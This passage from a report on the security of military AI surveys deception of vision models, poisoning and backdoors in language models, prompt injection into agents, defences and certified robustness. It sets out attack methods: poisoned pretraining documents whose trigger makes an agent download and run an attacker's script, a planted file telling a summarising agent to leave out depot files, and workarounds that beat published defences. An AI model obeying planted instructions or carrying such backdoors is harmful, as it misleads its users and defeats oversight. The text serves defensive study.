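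The Marines had no access to the model's weights, no substitute model and no printed pattern. They guessed that a system trained on walking people might not recognise people who moved differently, and deliberately created that distribution shift. The evidence is thin, because Scharre had the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and there is no published test report with the number of attempts or the detector's settings. The episode is a believable demonstration of a weakness in one prototype, but it does not show how often a fielded system would fail.

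The tyres on Russian bombers are much better documented. Commercial satellite images from 2023 show car tyres covering the wings and bodies of aircraft at Engels air base, but their purpose was less clear. Some observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane. Moore's explanation is informed, but no public evidence shows that the tyres ever made a missile miss.

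Ukrainian footage from the June 2025 drone raid shows drones reaching bombers that had tyres on them. Human operators helped to pick the targets, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The raid therefore doesn't show whether tyres can fool software that has to recognise the aircraft without human help.

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale. In August 2022 the Washington Post, citing a senior Ukrainian official, reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Photographs confirm that such decoys exist, but the missile count comes from a government with good reason to exaggerate. The decoys seem to have fooled people watching drone video, so they are only indirect evidence about deceiving AI.

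Russia sends cheap unarmed drones among its armed ones so that Ukraine will waste ammunition on them. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that these decoys made up more than half the drones aimed at Ukraine. That proportion is an estimate from people who track the drones closely, but Ukrainians have recovered plenty of wreckage. This is probably the best-documented case of mass deception in the war, though its main targets are radars and the people who use them.

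Interference with navigation has had the clearest measurable effect. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells in Ukraine hit their targets about 70% of the time at first, but only 6% some weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. The Washington Post reported a similar drop that May, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments. Neither account gave the number of shells fired, and much of the effect was presumably due to jamming rather than spoofing. Even so, the success rate from the first week would have been a badly misleading guide to how the shells performed in the rest of the war.

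### How much tailored attacks matter

Zhang and colleagues concluded that tailored attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to Pentagon systems than academic research implies. Their main argument is that these attacks take more resources than ordinary concealment, such as putting a vehicle in a shed. An attacker has to learn something about the model, design a pattern that works despite distance and weather, and keep it in place. To fool distant sensors, the pattern might have to be the size of a football field.

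Their experiment with voice recordings had a similar result. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings in Mandarin. A tailored attack lowered this to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56%. Recording slightly fewer sound samples per second, a change that listeners could not hear, lowered it to 32%. The comparison was a bit unfair to the tailored attack, because its designers had built it to fool transcription software instead of speaker identification. But an enemy with a limited budget would still reasonably start with the static.

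Another of RAND's arguments is weaker because it assumes that video frames are independent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, a model processing video at 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But neighbouring frames are not independent, so the patch's successes and failures would probably come in long runs. A vehicle could stay hidden for an entire pass and then be easily detected on the next one.

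*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) raises the same doubts as RAND about attacks described in academic papers. It notes that once an intruder has access to the network, an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one.

The philosopher David Danks takes the threat more seriously in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. He expects these attacks to be rare in civilian life because someone has to construct them carefully. But military robots are most attractive in places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy also has the most control over the surroundings and plenty of time to prepare. Danks also thinks the attacks cause different kinds of errors from older deceptions. Researchers once got an image model to classify a specially patterned toy turtle as a rifle, a mistake that no ordinary trick would lead an intelligence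 officer to make. People can catch such mistakes if they look at the original image, but a system that sorts thousands of hours of video may never show it to them. In December 2025, Shaza Arif warned in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that corrupted sensor data could lead to unintended escalation, but she cited no case in which a tailored attack had worked in the field.

There may be no public case of an adversary deceiving a military AI system through its sensors. The programme description for DARPA's *SABER*, which is building a red team to attack battlefield AI, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". RAND's findings are compatible with that, since they cover only one Jeep in one desert. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful hiding attack leaves nothing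 on the screen for the victim to report, and an army capable of such an attack would keep it secret.

The more practical reply to RAND is that simple deception already works, so it hardly matters whether anyone can make a mathematically optimal patch. Zhang and colleagues would agree with much of this, because they expect enemies to prefer simple methods. But they tend to treat those methods as a problem that armies had before AI, and the Marines' cardboard box doesn't fit that description. A human sentry would have noticed a box walking towards him, so the Marines were exploiting a weakness that the model introduced, and they needed no mathematics to do it. A force that replaces sentries with detectors therefore has to worry about tricks that wouldn't fool a person, in addition to the ones that armies already faced.

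Part of RAND's cost argument is probably also out of date. Coding agents can now do much of the engineering needed to design a patch, but they can't make a football-field-sized pattern easier to move. The 2022 conclusion still looks fairly sound for an aircraft that watches from 250 kilometres away with radar as well as cameras. The patrol drone is more vulnerable because it flies low, relies on one camera, and leaves the enemy a copy of its model whenever it crashes in enemy-held territory.

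## Corrupting the data, the supply chain and the instructions

An enemy can also corrupt a model before it enters service. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves. If the model gets worse at everything, ordinary tests will probably show it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it encounters a trigger the attacker chose.

Suppose a spy works for the company that labels the patrol drone's training images. He adds 300 photographs of tanks with three white bars on the turret and labels each one "no armoured vehicle". Training can most easily reduce the penalty on these images by giving a low score to anything with three white bars. Scores for other tanks barely change, so the model still gets 98% right when testers run it on 10,000 new images without the bars. Nor would 2,995 clean patrols expose the backdoor, because the enemy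 can wait until the war starts to paint the bars on.

### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a share of a language model's training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), a share of 0.1% means 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

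The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed string that served as the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make a model write normally until it read the trigger and then produce gibberish.

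The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each new token is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The attack worked even on the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for which the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of training tokens.

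The same was true of fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 is easy to over-apply because it comes from one simple behaviour, producing gibberish. An agent that started doing this would stop being useful, but its users would notice. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.

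### Backdoors that run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and put their models through the later stages of training too. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, they could use the same backdoor for theft and later for sabotage.

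One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear naturally on Anthropic's machines. A military equivalent might be a file path containing a brigade's name. The table shows how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

| Model size (weights) | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
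|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance on any single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The most effective poisoned documents looked like normal technical writing and stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but does not correct a false belief that it never addresses.

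The 0.1% share amounts to about 500,000 documents, so these results do not show that 250 documents can produce an agent that runs malicious commands. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of tasks, but this came from a single training run with the rare string. They did not test the most worrying combination, which is so few documents with the far more effective file path trigger.

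### Planting the poison

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up there. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor writing. The overall chance is

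0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would therefore need about 190,000 attempts, which automated software could make. At the same rate, 2,500 pages would take about 1.9 million attempts, and 500,000 would take nearly 400 million. The comparison is rough, because the comments were only a few dozen words long and a government could publish whole websites of its own.

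Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction training, the opposite of the trend in Hu and colleagues' experiments. But Graf and colleagues used a poison with no trigger, which nudged models towards a general preference, such as Boeing over Airbus. Ordinary training may weaken a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only in rare situations. Their largest model also had only 1.3 billion weights, and neither team tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

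### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models, which concentrate on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, repeat fragments of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way, and often respond to only part of the trigger. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and ranks the suspicious strings in it.

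*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If an assessor puts the chance that a model has such a backdoor at 1%, a clean scan should lower it to about 0.1%. By the trial-count formula, though, testing 13 clean models without a false alarm rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%.

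An enemy can also choose a type of backdoor that is hard for the scanner to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that poisoned models leak their triggers, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to that trigger. The Microsoft scanner also works less well when the bad output varies, as it would if a model wrote a different security flaw into each program. Microsoft has tried the scanner only on language models, so it does not help with the drone's white bars.

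In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it. A much simpler method, which tried about 24,000 short strings and checked which ones caused the bad behaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the strings, which a defender cannot count on being able to do. They concluded that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

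False alarms depend on how the developer trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test of the weights that caught every backdoor in the study but also flagged two clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. A correction removed both false alarms. A military buyer seldom knows a supplier's training settings, so it usually would not know whether the correction was needed.

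### Instructions hidden in the data

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to a language model's training, by planting instructions in material the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that security specialists often mistake prompt injection for SQL injection, an older problem that is easier to fix.

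SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as the name box of a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what the user typed. The database then treats the typed text as a name, even if it looks like a command.

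A language model has no equivalent separation, because its user's instructions and the documents it reads reach it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark documents as data, train the model to give priority to its user's instructions, or filter out suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder but cannot rule them out, and he has little faith in filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

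His argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model will ignore planted instructions, but it leaves open how often attacks succeed. People have no built-in barrier between orders and data either, yet a staff officer will not obey an order he finds in an enemy's letter. Training might make a model nearly as dependable, so the measured success rates of attacks matter.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement of these attacks, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Successes kept accumulating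 at a steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

Vulnerability to attack depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with safeguards on, attackers had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

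These figures may not apply to the newer models developers have since released. Comparing suppliers on more recent tests is also risky. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described an injection test on 85 recorded agent sessions, using an automated attacker trained against Claude models. That training might make the attacker more successful against Claude than against a rival that is no more secure.

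### An agent that reads captured documents

Suppose the headquarters agent summarises captured documents. Soldiers bring in a laptop with 600 files, and an officer wants to know by morning what the files say about enemy supply depots. The enemy planted one of them, a dull inventory, and wrote near the end that files mentioning the northern depot are duplicates and should be left out of any summary. If the agent complies, the officer gets a fluent summary of the other depots and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

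In a very similar scenario from the competition, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message told the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Dziemian and colleagues show a successful attack in which the agent did both and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary.

The planted inventory changes what happens to other, genuine documents. It contains no false claim about the depot, whereas the false documents that armies have long planted had to convince a reader of something untrue.

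The enemy would have a harder job than the participants did. They saw the agent's earlier conversation, knew exactly what action to aim for and watched how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind. On the other hand, an enemy can leave instructions in many files. If each has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others, 200 of them have a

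1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. The attempts would not really be independent, since a model that ignores one instruction will probably ignore a near copy of it, but the enemy can vary the wording.

To limit the damage, David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose material it is reading. An agent reading the enemy's files would then have only the enemy's privileges. It could not look up patrol routes, send messages or open other folders, so a planted instruction could not make it leak or delete anything.

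The rule does not protect the summary, because writing the summary is the agent's job. A separate session for each file would help, since an instruction in the inventory could then distort only the inventory's own summary. But something still has to combine the 600 summaries, and one of them might carry the instruction. The officer could also search the original files for the word "depot" and compare the hits with the summary. The search is crude, but no text in a file can make it skip another file.

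### Why commercial models widen the exposure

A commercial model poses an additional risk to a military buyer because its training data are largely public and shared with other models. The web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one major open training set and all of those in two others, so the same poisoned data could affect competing products. A brigade that checks one supplier's model against another's might therefore miss a backdoor that both share.

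Suppliers also keep much of their work secret. A customer who can reach the model only over a network connection cannot run Microsoft's scanner, because it needs the model's files. The models also change constantly, and every new version may introduce new poisoning. Scanning an old version therefore reveals little about the new one, and the Pentagon's 30-day adoption deadline leaves little time to scan again.

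Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this haste, which supporters justify as necessary to keep the United States ahead of China, defeats its own purpose. If speed means accepting lower safety and security thresholds, they write, adversaries will exploit the resulting weaknesses and the country may end up worse off. They want general-purpose models to meet the same standards of evidence as any other defence system. They also reject the idea that a model only has to do better than the average person, because models fail in different ways. A tired officer may overlook a file about the northern depot, but unlike a model, he will not skip it because of an instruction written in an inventory.

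DARPA's research guide argues for working with the companies. It acknowledges that they have neglected military needs that lack an immediate commercial payoff, and it proposes university research on the companies' own models to fill the gap. It also accepts that every link in the supply chain can introduce errors, and it proposes to address this with provenance, a verifiable record of where each component came from and what has changed. The tools include cryptographic signatures, training runs that others can repeat, and diff testing.

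Provenance would help against an intruder who swaps a model file, but less against poisoned training data. A signature shows that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it, but the supplier may have unknowingly signed a model with a backdoor. Diff testing reveals a new backdoor only if the trigger is among the test inputs. Repeating the training run would reproduce the backdoor, although an open record of the data would let investigators look for the poison afterwards.

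Avoiding commercial models would not remove the problem. A language model that the Pentagon trained itself would still need enormous amounts of text, most of it presumably from the same web pages, and far fewer outsiders would try to break it. The competition has already given British and American government institutes thousands of attacks on commercial models. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about evidence. A buyer who cannot inspect the weights or the data has to trust the supplier's claims about poisoning, and the Pentagon is a large enough customer to demand access to both.

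### When the supplier and the customer fall out

A supplier can also cause a failure without any enemy action, by withdrawing its model or restricting what the customer may do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over this. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

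In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days. At the time, Claude was reportedly running inside Maven, and the air campaign against Iran had just begun.

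The Pentagon holds that it should be able to use a model for any lawful purpose. The practical argument is that laws and commanders already restrict what a force may do, and a commander who also needs a company's permission may lose a tool mid-operation because the company interprets its terms differently. Anthropic objects that the government has punished it for a disagreement. In its petition to the appeals court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the Defense Secretary now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires.

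For an assessor, a supplier that openly refuses certain uses is very different from one that hides a backdoor. The refusal is no reason to think the model's other outputs are wrong, and the customer can read the limits before signing. But the headquarters could still lose its agent if the company withdraws the model or the Pentagon removes it. The removal order required units to replace Claude by early September, possibly with a model that nobody had tested in the same job. The best protection in either case is a second model that the unit has already tested, and staff who can do the work without a model.

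The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two places, and the courts have so far split. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals panel in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the restrictions also apply to defence contractors when they use Claude for Pentagon work.

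Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence, and the panel's ruling stands for now.

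## What robust training and certificates guarantee

A developer who expects an enemy to tamper with a model's images can include tampered images in its training, a method called adversarial training. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, reviewed over 300 publications and still rated this the most effective defence for image models. A certificate is a stronger defence, a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated bound will change the model's output. Within that bound, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Both methods require specifying in advance what the enemy can change.

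### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for the most damaging change δ inside the developer's own calculation:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

As before, L is the penalty and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. The weights are θ, and E is now the average over the training images. The inner part finds the permitted change to each image that gives the highest penalty, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep that penalty low.

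Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a typical set-up in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and let S contain every change that moves no colour value by more than 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The training program starts from a random change inside that limit. For each colour value, it works out which direction raises the penalty, moves the value 2/255 that way, and trims anything past the limit. After ten such steps, it updates the weights using the resulting image. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

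Ten steps usually produce a strong attack, but not necessarily the worst one in S. A model can therefore do well against the attacks used in training and still be vulnerable to others in S.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Models that resist attacks tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table gives the figures for the most robust model on two benchmarks. One of them, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and is much harder than the other.

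| Benchmark and attack bound | Best ordinary model, untouched images | Most robust model, untouched images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on untouched images comes from comparing different model designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these images, depending on the benchmark.

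The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and the list is incomplete. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large model on web-scale data. It reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 71.0% under attack, presumably at the usual bound of 4/255. Size also seems to help in robots. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), ordinary training gave the best accuracy but no protection, and adversarial training reduced accuracy less in larger models.

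Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an attack always defeats the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the table, and the enemy attacks a share s of the images. The two error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − s) × 0.5% + s × 100%

robust model: (1 − s) × 6.4% + s × 24.7%

They are equal when s is about 7%. If the enemy attacks fewer images than that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall.

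For the patrol drone, s is probably close to zero for this kind of attack, because shifting every pixel by a few steps requires access to the video feed. A printed sheet on a roof changes a small part of the image by far more than 8/255, so the 75.3% does not apply to it. Developers can put printed sheets in S instead, but the model then gains robustness to printed sheets rather than to small shifts in every pixel.

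More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve to their accuracy under attack, which levelled off at about 90%. Matching human performance with current methods would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the thing on the label. The remaining errors may therefore come more from the benchmark than from the models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied ImageNet models trained against the 4/255 bound and found that resistance to small changes does not make a model categorize images as people do.

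### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a new defence against published attacks, which they know about while designing it and may even train on. A real attacker studies the defence first and then looks for something it misses. When RAND's researchers retrained their radar model on images with corner reflectors, the model recovered nearly all its lost precision, but an enemy who heard about the retraining could try other shapes.

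*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences meant to protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get past a model's restrictions). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used software to propose attacks, score the results, keep the best and try again. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. They broke most of the defences in over 90% of cases.

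One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A typical successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request does not stop this attack, because the model performs the malicious action as part of fulfilling the request.

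Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request for a summary. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the untrusted text must have prompted them, so MELON raises an alarm. The search beat this defence 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When given that information, it found a simple workaround, telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was writing a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

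Separate filters that screen text for attacks did little better. Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers. People were still better than software at finding attacks. On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

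The success rate was lower in the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, at fewer than one attempt in ten, but the contest counted individual attempts, while an adaptive search may make many attempts before it finds one that works. An enemy might also lack the search's ample computing power and its access to the filters' confidence scores, which it used to adjust its attacks on them. If the headquarters agent uses a commercial model and a published defence, however, the enemy can set up its own copy of that combination and practise on it.

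A single working attack is enough to prove that a defence is breakable, but a defence that survives a test may still be broken by someone other than those testers. Survival is stronger evidence if the testers knew the design, had time and tried hard to break it.

### The Go experiments

The board game Go should be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. The rules are exact, and an opponent can make only legal moves, one at a time. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

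*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo does not detect. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

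*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix this. KataGo's developer had already added practice games that started from ring positions. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The results depend on how many steps the defending program searches before each move, and 64 steps are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

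| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

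Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick. The attacker that won 91% of games instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from taking one back.

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The new attacker that beat it 81% of the time at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, but that attacker had needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, while finding enough different attacks to train on took much more. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side.

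A human beginner can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation. KataGo saw many examples and apparently learned those examples instead of the general idea. If that happens in a game with exact rules, a detector trained on 50 patterned tarpaulins could easily fail on the 51st. The attackers did have the great advantage of unlimited practice against an unchanging copy of the defender. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone has the same advantage until the next software update.

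### Randomised smoothing

If a model still classifies 62% of images correctly when testers attack it, its true robustness is at most 62%, because a better attack might lower the figure. A certificate instead gives a minimum accuracy that no attack within the specified bound can push the model below.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best-known certificate for large image models. The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The defender then runs the model on all the copies and takes the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer.

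An attacker who changes the image shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. The size of the shift, r, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. If r is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies look much like the old ones, so most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, the winning answer's share of the vote falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

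Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 because 99% of such numbers are below 2.33. The answer keeps its majority as long as the expression in the outer brackets is above zero. No change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can therefore alter the result. The full formula also uses the runner-up's share of the vote. This simpler version, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives, assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, so it can only understate the safe distance.

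With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16, which is small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. To stay within R, an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of one step out of 255. ImageNet attackers on the leaderboard may change each value by up to four steps.

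A patch covering 1% of the image contains about 1,505 values. If the attacker can change each one from 0 to 1, the total change is √1,505 ≈ 38.8, about 33 times the bound. Even turning one black pixel white is a change of √3 ≈ 1.73, more than the certificate covers.

The defender also has to estimate p by running the model, and the trial-count formula applies again. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Doubling R at the same noise level would require a p of about 0.999998, and about 1.8 million copies would all have to agree to support that claim. Even 299 copies per frame, at 30 frames a second, require almost 9,000 model runs every second, which is a lot for a small drone's computer. Adding more noise would also increase R, but it obscures the target as well as the attack.

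Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model was both correct and certified for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers have improved on this, partly by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and have certified regions of other shapes. It also notes several negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

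Some certificates avoid random sampling. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes interval bound propagation, which tracks the full range of values that each layer of a model could produce. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a layer doubles it, the output must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The result is certain instead of 95% certain, but the calculation takes too much time and memory to be practical for large models and detailed images.

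### Certificates for patches

Patches need a different kind of certificate, one that assumes a limit on the area an attacker can change but not on how much the colours change. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described one in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). The model classifies the whole image from one narrow vertical band at a time, and each result counts as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from the bands it touches.

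Suppose there are 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. A square patch over 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, so it touches at most 22 + 19 − 1 = 40 bands. At worst, 40 votes move from the right answer to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 80. If the right answer wins by 160 votes to 64, the margin is 96, so no patch of this size can change the result.

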